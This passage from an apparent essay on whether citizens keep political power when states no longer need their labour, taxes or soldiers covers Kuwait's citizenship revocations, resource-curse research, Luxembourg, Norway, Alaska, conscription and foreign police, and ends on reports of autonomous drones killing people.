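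In the UAE, ruling families and other business owners profited directly from growth outside the oil sector, and citizens had no parliament that could block it. Dubai built ports, hotels and whole districts of apartments for foreigners. Herb presents Kuwait as the most politically open of the Gulf monarchies and the slowest to develop an economy beyond oil.

The difference may also have arisen because Dubai had little oil left and had to find something else to sell, whether or not its citizens could vote. But Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the UAE's oil, also spent heavily on new industries, which suggests that necessity was not the whole reason.

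Kuwait is evidence against a simple version of Amodei's claim. For much of the period from 1963 to 2024, its citizens had a parliament that could defeat the government, even though foreigners did most of the work and oil funded the state. Parliament's strength can't have come from citizens' importance to the economy. The threat from Iraq may have mattered more. Iraq claimed the whole of Kuwait in 1961, a year before Kuwait adopted its constitution, and this gave Kuwait's ruler good reason to want loyal citizens and friends abroad.

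Kuwait's emirs also closed parliament in 1976 and 1986, and restored it in 1981 and 1992, the second time after Iraq had invaded. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports that the invasion convinced leading members of the ruling family that a more open parliament would strengthen Kuwait's standing abroad and give the state democratic legitimacy in another crisis. Citizens got their vote back when their rulers needed political support, although the oil and most of the work depended on them no more than before.

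### Kuwait since 2024

Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah became emir of Kuwait in December 2023. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in April 2024, but on 10 May he dissolved it before it had met and suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years. He said that people were using democratic tools in ways "inconsistent with the customs and traditions of the good, native Kuwaitis". The country had held four elections in under four years, and quarrels between ministers and parliament had blocked much legislation, so some citizens welcomed a break from parliament.

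The government had begun revoking people's citizenship two months earlier. The Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6% of the 1.545 million citizens in the official figures. Many wives, children and grandchildren held citizenship through the people named in the decrees. An academic who spoke anonymously to New Lines Magazine estimated that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000, or 16% to 19% of all citizens, but this estimate is much less certain than the count from the decrees.

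Kuwaiti officials say they are revoking the citizenship of people who used forged papers or kept a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. Some fraud did occur. One man became a citizen when an official, grateful for a gift of three sheep, put the man's photograph on a missing applicant's file. The government has also said its changes to the law are meant to protect "the national fabric", according to *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*, by the campaign group ADHRB. In 2025 the emir spoke of "returning Kuwait to its native people".

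But fraud can't explain most of the cases, since New Lines found that most of those affected had become citizens legally. They included an estimated 31,703 women who lost their citizenship between December 2024 and February 2025. These women had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis and had given up their earlier nationality to get it. A former member of parliament told the magazine that the real target was Kuwaiti democracy. Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026) notes that rights groups say the government has also gone after its political opponents.

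The history of the vote gives those critics some support. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who hoped to become crown prince, wanted Bedouin votes in parliament, so he had large numbers of Bedouins registered as citizens "by origin". That status was meant for families settled in Kuwait since before 1920. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975. Parliament gave full political rights to the children of naturalised citizens in 1994 and to women in 2005. But Bedouins eventually became the main part of the opposition, which gave the ruling family a reason to want a smaller electorate.

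On 23 August 2026, Kuwait's emir barred naturalised citizens from voting. They could previously vote 30 years after becoming Kuwaiti, but could never stand for parliament, according to *Kuwait strips naturalized citizens of voting rights*, an Agence France-Presse report in GMA News. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights interprets the law as covering their descendants too. The ban has no immediate effect because Kuwait has no parliament, but it will matter if elections return. Analysts told Agence France-Presse that the government may want a smaller electorate after years of political crisis.

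Kuwaiti citizens have lost other ways to influence or challenge the government. They used to elect ten of the sixteen members of the Municipal Council, but the government has appointed all sixteen since May 2026, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens denied right to elect Representatives to Municipal Council* (2026). A decree in April sharply limited the courts' power to review decisions on nationality. In September, the country's highest court sentenced several former members of parliament to prison, some for social media posts, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights reported.

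Kuwait is still revoking citizenship. In October the government took it from 415 people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). It took citizenship from 33 more on 6 December, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

Kuwaitis can now have state welfare without a political voice, but their situations differ by citizenship status. Citizens by origin still have their salaries and free hospitals, but for now they have no parliament. Naturalised citizens can keep the same benefits but would have no vote even if parliament returned. People who lose their citizenship can lose both welfare and political voice. In *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, Stockwood (2026) writes that they can no longer count on things such as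 jobs, pensions, health care and bank accounts. The interior minister said that women who had been citizens by marriage could get some benefits back, but only if their "security file is clean".

### Do benefits buy obedience?

The usual explanation of Gulf politics is a bargain in which the ruler provides jobs and services without taxing anyone, and citizens leave politics to the ruler. This reverses the bargain in which citizens pay taxes in return for a political voice. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out an influential version of this explanation in *The Rentier State* (1987).

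Qatar fits this account fairly well. Its citizens are among the richest people in the world, and they have rarely protested in large numbers. They elected most of a national council for the first time in 2021. Official results show that more than 90% of voters in a 2024 referendum approved changes that ended those elections. But Qatar has no legal opposition parties to campaign for a "no", so it is hard to know how many voters were really content.

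The bargain explains Kuwait much less well. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for over a year. But that November, protesters who were angry about corruption and wanted a new government stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks. A secure income may even have made it easier for Kuwaitis to take part in politics, since civil servants who finish work at half past two have time to attend meetings.

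When the political scientist Justin Gengler surveyed households in Bahrain in 2009, he found that support for the government depended more on whether people were Sunni or Shia than on how well off they were. Bahrain has less oil money per citizen than its richer neighbours, so perhaps its rulers couldn't pay enough to win support. But Shia citizens who believed that the state distrusted them had a complaint that more money would not settle. The citizens in Boodrookas's history of Kuwaiti unions also wanted more than benefits for themselves, since they campaigned for foreigners' rights while their own benefits were growing.

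Oil-funded benefits can also keep discontented citizens quiet, because the more they receive from the state, the more it can take away. A Kuwaiti who criticises the emir risks prison, and one who loses citizenship may also lose a salary and a pension. Some critics lost their citizenship after commenting online, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents*.

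Fear is only one reason for the silence since 2024. Some Kuwaitis told New Lines Magazine that they had lost faith in the opposition's leaders. All these explanations predict few protests, so we can't tell from the silence which is right. The magazine's interviews at least show that fear is part of it. One young man whose family had broken no rules thought he might wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti.

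The Kuwaiti state still depends on the work of one group of citizens, who hold many of the jobs in the oil industry. In April 2016 thousands of them went on strike over planned pay cuts. Oil output fell by more than half on the first day, but the strikers went back after three days without a deal. *Kuwaiti Oil Workers Succeed in Damping Sector from Privatisation*, by the global union federation IndustriALL, describes an earlier five-day strike at the Mina al-Ahmadi refinery over a cut in the workforce. Both strikes were over the workers' own pay or jobs, and oil workers did not stop production when the emir closed parliament in 2024.

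## Do governments always listen less when citizens' work does not fund them?

This question can't be answered from the Gulf monarchies alone, because most of their ruling families held power long before anyone found oil and might not have held elections even if no one had found it. Researchers have therefore compared dozens of countries that have oil or mineral wealth with dozens that don't. Many of them believe in a political "resource curse", meaning that such wealth leaves a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been.

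### Oil and democracy around the world

The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test in 2001. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, call it a landmark and count almost 4,000 citations. Ross had data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, including a democracy score from 0 to 10. He used each country's oil exports to predict its score five years later, after allowing for its income, its previous score, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A country as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it would have without the oil.

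Exports of food and other farm goods did not do the same harm. This fits the idea that the harm comes from money the state gets easily, since farming employs many people and brings the government little rent. But lower taxes explained only part of oil's estimated effect, which shrank by 17% when Ross controlled for the share of each government's revenue that came from taxes.

Ross also tried a version that looked only at changes within countries, setting aside lasting differences between them. The effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in that version, and much of the later argument is about why.

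### Comparing countries and following one country

Sarun and Belmar are two invented neighbouring countries, each with a democracy score out of 100. In 1960 neither has oil, and Sarun scores 20 and Belmar 25. Sarun then strikes oil. By 2000 Sarun scores 30 and Belmar 70.

Comparing how much Sarun and Belmar improved gives a better estimate of the harm from oil than comparing their scores in 2000 or looking at Sarun alone. Sarun rose by 10 points and Belmar by 45, so the harm would be 35 points. The gap in 2000 was 40 points, but 5 of those points are older than the oil. Sarun's rise, taken alone, could suggest that oil did no harm. But if a foreign power was propping up Sarun's generals because it had a naval base there, some of the 35 points are due to the base.

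In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier researchers had made the first mistake. Haber and Menaldo followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them. In 19 the two rose and fell together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. When they pooled 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and allowed for lasting differences between them, more oil income went with slightly more democracy, if anything.

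Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that half of this work made the second mistake. Haber and Menaldo had found that oil countries became a little more democratic after the 1970s and treated this as evidence against the resource curse. But countries without oil had become much more democratic over the same period.

Andersen and Ross also objected to the dates the data covered. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than a century of the data could reveal almost nothing about oil's effect. For decades after that, a few Western companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s governments seized the oilfields or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil harms democracy by enriching the state, it could hardly have done much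 harm before the 1970s.

Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's data by date. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

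The timing is good evidence for a curse, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Among the oil producers after 1984, oil accounted for only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change, because the records of when each state took control aren't reliable enough.

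### Is the curse mostly an Arabian one?

Ross (2015) reviewed the hundreds of studies published since 2001 and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), Ross added that researchers still disagree a good deal about how petroleum does this harm. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, statistically combined the results of earlier studies and found that more oil went with less democracy worldwide, but that the strength of the link varied between regions and between countries with different institutions. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried three measures of political freedom and several methods, and found no reliable long-run effect on any of the measures.

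Smith and Waldner go further than most sceptics and think the curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers have become democracies since the early 1980s. Mexico and Indonesia, both long-standing dictatorships with a lot of oil, became democracies around 2000.

Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf states distort the statistics. Of two sheikhdoms with a few thousand people each in 1900, one might turn out to have oil, get foreign protection and survive as an independent monarchy, while a larger neighbour absorbs the other, which has no oil. Only the first appears in a modern list of countries, so there is no small, oil-free sheikhdom to compare it with. When they corrected for this, they no longer found an oil curse. They even suggest that oil has helped some new democracies to last.

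Their argument is persuasive about Qatar, but other tests suggest that the Gulf isn't the whole explanation. In 2001, when Ross controlled for whatever else was special about the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% but did not vanish. Later work with better government revenue data also found a resource curse after excluding the Middle East and North Africa.

### Revenue that does not come from taxes

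In that later work, *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (2014), Prichard, Salardi and Segal used a new set of government accounts covering about 155 countries from 1990 to 2010. Most earlier researchers had measured a country's oil production, although the theory is about how much money reaches the government and how much of it comes from taxpayers. Prichard and colleagues counted taxes on oil companies as non-tax revenue because that money doesn't come from the general population.

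They then estimated the chance that a typical developing country under authoritarian rule would become a democracy in any one year. The last column below extends their estimates to 20 years, assuming the chance stays the same each year.

| Non-tax revenue as a share of GDP | Chance of becoming a democracy in one year | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 8% |

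These differences are large, though the estimate for 20% is imprecise. In the published version, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) add that the effect works slowly and comes mainly from oil rather than other minerals, because governments are better at capturing oil income.

Prichard and colleagues found much weaker evidence that taxes promote democracy. Depending on the method, higher taxes were associated with more democracy, less democracy or no change, and most often the result was not statistically significant. They suggest that the order of events may be distorting the results. A government might grant a parliament first, in the hope of collecting more tax later. Or taxpayers might win reforms by refusing to pay, in which case revenue would fall just before the country became more democratic.

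For citizens who already have a vote, the more important question is whether money from elsewhere puts that vote at risk. Prichard and colleagues found no significant effect of non-tax revenue on whether democracies survived, but their data included only 16 cases of a democracy becoming an autocracy, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Their central estimate was that a democracy with non-tax revenue of 2% of GDP had a 99% chance of lasting another year, compared with 98% for one with non-tax revenue of 20%. If that difference is real, 81% of democracies at the lower level would still be democracies after 20 years, compared with 66% at the higher level.

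The share of revenue from taxes did seem to matter in democracies, since those that relied more on taxes were more likely to survive. Part of the reason could be that people pay taxes more willingly under a government they chose. Prichard and colleagues found signs that reliance on taxes and democratic survival influenced each other.

### What happens when a government starts to tax people

In a study published in 2020, the economist Jonathan Weigel tested whether a person who gets a tax bill starts to expect more from the government, which national statistics can't show. He ran the study in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government was about to collect a property tax that hardly anyone had ever paid. Weigel arranged for the government to choose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods would get the full campaign, in which collectors went door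 to door, registered each property and asked for payment.

In neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in those without it. Weigel also counted how many people came to town hall meetings with officials or handed in a form assessing the government's performance. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part required time and transport worth about a day's household income for the average person, so it showed more commitment than answering a survey.

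If only the people who paid had become more active, the tax would have had to lead more than four in ten of them to start taking part, which seems high. More likely, a visit from the collector also led some people who never paid to take part. They came to believe that the government had more money than they had thought and that it owed them more in return. So the campaign may have worked partly by showing people that the state existed and expected something from them.

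Laura Paler's 2013 study reports an experiment in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java that was expecting new income from oil. She randomly led some residents to think of the district's budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office. Paler also gave some residents details of how the district spent its money. These details roused the windfall group more than the tax group, so part of the difference may come from how much people know. Taxpayers have a reason to look for the information, while people living on a windfall may get angry only if somebody gives it to them.

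But in experiments in Ghana and Uganda, which Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues published in 2019, people demanded about as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. Citizens may feel that the country's oil belongs to them. Whether taxes make people demand more therefore seems to depend on the place, or on whether they actually have to hand over money.

These experiments measured what citizens asked for, which a government can ignore. Kananga's residents were also facing a tax for the first time, whereas citizens of a rich democracy who stopped paying tax would still have habits, parties and newspapers from the years when they paid. Studying a property tax of a few dollars can help explain why people make demands on a state, but it can't show whether a parliament would survive for 50 years without taxpayers.

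### Luxembourg runs on other people's work

A state can also do without most of its citizens' work by taxing the work of others. STATEC's *Panorama of the Luxembourg labour market on May 1st* (2024) counted 489,000 employees in Luxembourg, of whom one in four was a national and 47% commuted from abroad. Most of the rest were foreigners living in Luxembourg. The business magazine Paperjam reported nearly the same shares for the end of 2025, when 129,000 people commuted from France and just over 50,000 each from Belgium and Germany. Nationals have been a minority of employees since the 1990s.

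Luxembourg is nonetheless a full parliamentary democracy. When Grand Duke Henri said in 2008 that he could not in conscience sign a law allowing euthanasia, parliament changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

Only citizens can vote in Luxembourg's national elections, and voting is compulsory for them up to the age of 75. Foreign residents can vote in local elections, and those from other EU countries can also vote for Luxembourg's members of the European Parliament. Commuters can't vote in any of these elections, but they can vote for the Chamber of Employees, which gives its opinion on bills affecting workers. Parliament doesn't have to follow the Chamber's advice.

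Commuters pay income tax on their wages mainly to Luxembourg, where they work, and their employers deduct it from their pay. So a French nurse who works at a hospital in Luxembourg helps to fund the state but can't vote in its parliamentary elections. Banks, investment funds and other companies also pay a large share of Luxembourg's taxes.

In June 2015 Luxembourg's government asked citizens whether foreigners should be able to vote in national elections, but only if they had lived in the country for at least ten years and had already voted there in a local or European election. 78% of voters said no. The largest opposition party had argued that foreigners who wanted a vote should become citizens, and a law in 2017 made that easier by cutting the required residence from seven years to five. Applicants can keep their old nationality but usually have to pass a test in spoken Luxembourgish.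 Neither the proposal nor the law helps commuters, because they don't live in the country.

Luxembourg therefore resembles the Gulf in one way, since citizens chose not to share the national vote with most of the people who do the work. But foreigners can become citizens of Luxembourg much more easily than of Qatar, and foreign workers there are much better off. The median wage in 2024 was €24 an hour, the second highest in the EU according to STATEC. A commuter from Metz who dislikes the pay or the tax can look for work in France without moving house. Even without a vote, this gives commuters some of the influence that Bates and Lien expected taxpayers to have if they could easily leave.

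It is harder to explain why citizens have kept their political voice. One possible reason is that Luxembourg still needs much of their work. About half of the employees living in the country are nationals, and many work in government, where jobs often require Luxembourgish. If every employee produced the same amount, a ten-day strike by nationals would cut the year's output by about 0.7%, and probably by more once ministries, schools and police stopped working. Foreigners' work has also mostly added to citizens' work rather than replacing it, and citizens have kept well-paid jobs.

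Another reason is that nobody in Luxembourg is well placed to take the vote away. All adult citizens have had it since 1919, when steel was the country's main industry. Foreign workers were already important then, and *Current and Future Challenges Faced by Third-Country Nationals* (2025) notes that the economy has always depended on them. The commuters aren't trying to govern Luxembourg, and the grand duke has neither a private income from oil nor an army loyal to his family. EU membership makes a coup even less attractive, because the country's banks and employers rely on open borders with three democracies.

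So Luxembourg is strong evidence that citizens can remain in charge without doing most of the work or paying most of the tax. But we can't infer from it what would happen if citizens did almost none of the work, or if the money that foreign workers now earn as taxed wages went to a few owners instead.

### Norway saves the money and Alaska hands it out

Norway is the usual example of an exception to the resource curse. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) contrasts it with mineral-rich countries that monarchs or a few oligarchs control. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913, decades before drillers struck oil at Ekofisk, its first big field, in 1969.

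Norway's government takes most of the profit from the country's oil and gas through a 78% tax on the companies and its own large stakes. Since 1996 it has put the money it doesn't need into a fund that invests only abroad. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a guideline politicians agreed in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return, which they put at 4% a year and later cut to 3%. Parliament decides the amount in each budget and can exceed the guideline in a bad year, as it did during the pandemic.

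These withdrawals pay for roughly a quarter of the national budget. Norwegians cover most of the rest through some of the world's higher taxes, and most adults have jobs. Norway shows that a democracy can have huge oil wealth and keep its elections. But it is a weaker exception than it first appears, because its government has never stopped needing its taxpayers, so the theory of tax bargaining would also predict that Norwegians keep their voice.

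Alaska comes much closer to not needing its citizens' money. After oil began to flow from Prudhoe Bay in 1977, the state abolished its income tax, and it has no general sales tax. For decades oil revenue funded most of the state government. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend from its earnings.

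In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut Alaskans' dividend by about half, to $1,022, because oil prices had fallen and the state had a large budget deficit. The prince in the canal state did the same to Leila, but unlike her, Alaskans could go to court and vote. The state's highest court upheld the cut. Walker withdrew from the 2018 election after falling behind, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend.

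But the full dividend did not return permanently. The legislature also had to pay for schools and roads, and by 2025 the payment was down to $1,000. Voting out the governor who cut the dividend did not ensure that the next one would find enough money to pay it in full. Voters were also reluctant to fund the state themselves. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using some of the fund's earnings for government, and the income tax has never returned. Kuwaiti voters similarly protected their salaries.

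Alaska is also part of a much larger democracy. Its residents pay federal taxes, and a governor who tried to cancel elections would face federal courts and eventually federal troops. Those courts have already limited how Alaska can share out its oil money. The state first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since 1959, so someone who arrived in 1979 would have received far less than a long-time resident. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newer residents unfairly, and Alaska had to pay everyone the same. Without that ruling, Alaska might have ended up with higher and lower ranks of citizens, much as Kuwait did.

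### Do older institutions explain the difference?

Norway and Alaska had working elections before they had much oil, and the Gulf states did not. According to a popular explanation, oil strengthens whoever controls the state when the money arrives, so an elected parliament will put the money under public control and a ruling family will use it to stay in power.

Masi and Ricciuti, in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this on 12 countries. They compared each one with a weighted average of countries that had no oil shock but had looked similar beforehand. If the country later became less democratic than this average, oil was a likely cause. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that had been highly democratic beforehand. This is better evidence than a simple contrast between Norway and Kuwait, though a sample of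 12 countries is bound to include few established democracies.

Old democracies also tend to be rich, so it is hard to credit their institutions alone. Ross's 2001 estimates imply that a given oilfield harms democracy about six times as much in a country with an income of $800 a head as in one with $8,000. A Norwegian engineer in 1970 could make a good living without government favours, and a rich country's government had plenty of income besides oil to tax.

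Some countries don't fit the explanation. Schmoll and Swenson (2024), in *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse*, use Timor-Leste to challenge the view that democracies survive oil wealth because of strong existing institutions or good management of the money. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002, poor and badly damaged after 24 years of Indonesian occupation. It is one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world, yet power has changed hands several times through elections.

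About four decades of competitive elections did not protect Venezuelans' political voice. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when oil already dominated its economy, and Terry Lynn Karl, whom Smith and Waldner cite, argued that oil money helped keep that democracy stable. Then oil prices fell, and voters abandoned the old parties. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and with the help of a new oil boom, he and his successor took apart the courts and elections that might have removed them. One could reply that Venezuela's institutions must have been weaker than Norway's, but that reasoning is circular if the only sign of weakness is that they later failed.

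Smith and Waldner consider both a government's institutions and the groups it relies on for support. This approach might explain why some oil dictatorships fell and others didn't, and it fits Kuwait, where the ruling family reopened parliament when it needed allies. It also means an old constitution protects citizens best while powerful people still have a reason to obey it.

Norway also has not had its oil for very long. Roman voters were still winning reforms 44 years after they stopped paying their levy, and the generals took over only decades after that.

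## What changes when outsiders or machines do the fighting and policing?

Rome's generals could take over the Republic because their soldiers obeyed them. Strikes and tax boycotts cost a ruler money, but a ruler with loyal troops can often suppress them. If the troops refuse, the ruler may be unable to collect taxes, clear protesters from a square or hold the palace. Citizens whose work and taxes nobody needed could still have this leverage, as long as the soldiers and police came from among them.

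### When soldiers refuse orders

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many of the troops there were conscripts, who heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding them to help the plotters. Enough of them disobeyed their officers that the coup collapsed within days.

One person's refusal is much easier to overcome. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him and found other commanders, and in early June the army shot its way into the city.

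Soldiers can also refuse to defend a democracy. When right-wing troops marched into Berlin in March 1920, the German army's leaders would not fight them, and the elected government fled. A general strike defeated the coup in less than a week, with help from civil servants who ignored the plotters' orders. So workers can sometimes save a government that its army has abandoned, at least when those seizing power can't run the country without them.

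### Mass armies and the vote

A ruler who needs a few thousand soldiers can pick loyal ones, but one who needs millions has to take almost anybody. For most of history no ruler could feed that many, because armies lived off the land and had to keep moving or starve. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and countries with more railway mobilised more of their people. States became able to field armies of up to a tenth of their population. Armies did not grow comparably after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army.

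Poorer men were more likely to gain the vote when their country was at war and used conscription. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined countries where some men still lacked the vote, and found 47 occasions when poorer men gained it. Without conscription, the yearly chance of this was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime, which is not a statistically significant difference, but 11.9% in wartime. If those chances stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have a 40% chance of widening the vote, compared with 6% without it.

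The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 47 cases. But the conscripts were nearly all men, and conscription did not make countries more likely to pass separate reforms giving women the vote. This makes it less likely that wars simply encouraged every kind of reform.

Britain introduced conscription in 1916, when about 40% of its men had no vote. When Parliament extended the vote in 1918, it rewarded fighting more reliably than work. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to 19-year-olds who had served in the war, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years. Women over 30 could vote if they or their husbands met a property test, but many of the women who had made the army's shells were younger.

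In 1917, when it needed support for conscription, Canada's government also changed who could vote. It gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers, and took it from many citizens born in enemy countries.

A vote won this way did not always bring much power. Nearly all German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the emperor chose the chancellor. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription did not make countries more likely to become democracies in a fuller sense. This was true even just after a war, when armed men were coming home and revolution should have been most likely. The finding suggests that governments gave soldiers the vote as compensation rather than out of fear of revolt.

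Conscription did not protect democracies from coups. Conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973, and Argentina had several coups while it had conscription. Soldiers who don't want to take part still need to know that others will refuse too, which is hard to arrange in an army that works well. Ingesson and colleagues think the attitudes of officers matter more than how the army recruits.

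Autocracies have raised mass armies without giving citizens much say. A ruler who needs soldiers must reward or threaten them, but the reward doesn't have to be a vote. Stalin mobilized more than 30 million people during the Second World War, while Soviet elections remained a formality. Since 2022, Russia has paid large bonuses to men who volunteer to fight in Ukraine.

### What mass armies cost the rich

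Governments at war also taxed the rich far more heavily. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that this was a matter of fairness. If poor men had to risk their lives while factory owners made money from the war, the owners should at least pay for it. In the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. Rates rose much less in countries that stayed out.

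Governments might also have raised taxes on the rich because wars are expensive and the rich have the money, without feeling any obligation to soldiers. Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries in *War, inequality, and taxation* and concluded that mass warfare raised these taxes only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

The gain could also be temporary. Congress raised the top American income tax rate from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, but had cut it to 25% by 1925. British men, however, kept the vote after they left the army. A government can change a tax rate more easily than it can take the vote from millions of people, because they can use that vote to punish politicians who try.

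### Soldiers bought abroad

Some rulers avoided making offers to their own subjects by buying soldiers from elsewhere. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers relied on *mamluks*, slave soldiers from non-Muslim lands. They usually arrived as boys, trained for years and then gained their freedom. Even then, they had no local families and owed their careers to their master.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs ruled in western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century. Christian kings then began to rule longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap widened. They link this gap to how rulers in each region raised their armies.

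Suppose a king needs 1,000 horsemen, and forty lords bring 25 each in return for their land. If ten lords stay at home, the king loses a quarter of his army, so he has good reason to consult them before he starts a war. A sultan who buys 1,000 mamluks can ignore ten angry landowners, because they have no soldiers to withhold. But they also have little reason to help him if somebody tries to overthrow him. On this account, bargaining with the lords limited European kings and made their thrones safer. Blaydes and Chaney suggest it may also explain why England, and not Egypt, had the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament's supporters replaced a king.

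Military recruitment alone may not explain such a long chain of events. Inheritance could explain some of the difference in how long rulers reigned, since European crowns increasingly passed to the eldest son, while a sultan might leave several sons by different mothers and no fixed rule for choosing between them. A long reign also doesn't show that a ruler was accountable, and the lords who limited a king's power did not represent his peasants.

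The sultans were independent of local landowners, but they came to depend on the mamluks instead. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph in Samarra, in what is now Iraq, and rival groups of soldiers installed and removed four more caliphs over the next nine years. In 1250 mamluks in Egypt killed the sultan Turanshah and soon took the throne themselves.

The Mamluks held Egypt until 1517. According to Blaydes, they controlled most of its farmland as a group and granted pieces to individual soldiers, who could lose them again. Ordinary Egyptians gained no political voice. The outsiders had become the ruling class, and their frequent coups mostly moved power from one group of soldiers to another. Athens had used slaves as police without risking such a takeover, but its citizens still made up most of the army.

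### Bahrain's foreign police

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia. The government has long kept most Shia out of the army and police, and has recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria. A policeman from Pakistan is unlikely to have relatives among the protesters, and his job and right to stay depend on the government.

In February 2011 tens of thousands of Bahrainis gathered at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital to demand political reform. Police stormed their camp before dawn on 17 February and killed four people. The protesters returned, and in March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the UAE arrived to support the government. Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout two days later. Trade unions had called a general strike, and employers dismissed more than 2,000 workers.

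That July, Al Jazeera reported that Bahrain had recently recruited at least 2,500 former servicemen from Pakistan, which may have enlarged its riot police and national guard by half. In November, an independent commission appointed by the king recommended that the security forces recruit from all of Bahrain's communities.

Foreign police probably made the crackdown easier, but they weren't the only reason it worked. Bahraini Sunnis also served in the security forces, and the army stayed loyal. In Syria, where protests began a month later, the army consisted of citizens. Thousands of soldiers deserted, but the government kept control of its most important units, whose officers came largely from President Assad's Alawite minority. A ruler can get much of the benefit of foreign troops by carefully choosing which citizens serve.

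Opposition groups accuse Bahrain's government of giving foreign recruits citizenship to increase the Sunni share of the population. The government denies this, and there are no reliable public figures. If the critics are right, these recruits received citizenship that Gulf states almost never give to the foreigners who build their roads.

### Automated weapons and policing in 2026

Armies have long used weapons that work without an operator. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, as a researcher points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). The new development is a drone that can adapt to its surroundings and choose a target nobody picked in advance.

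Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier. Ten drones used AI to identify their targets and killed at least two soldiers. This was probably the first time fully autonomous drones had killed anyone. In July 2026 autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

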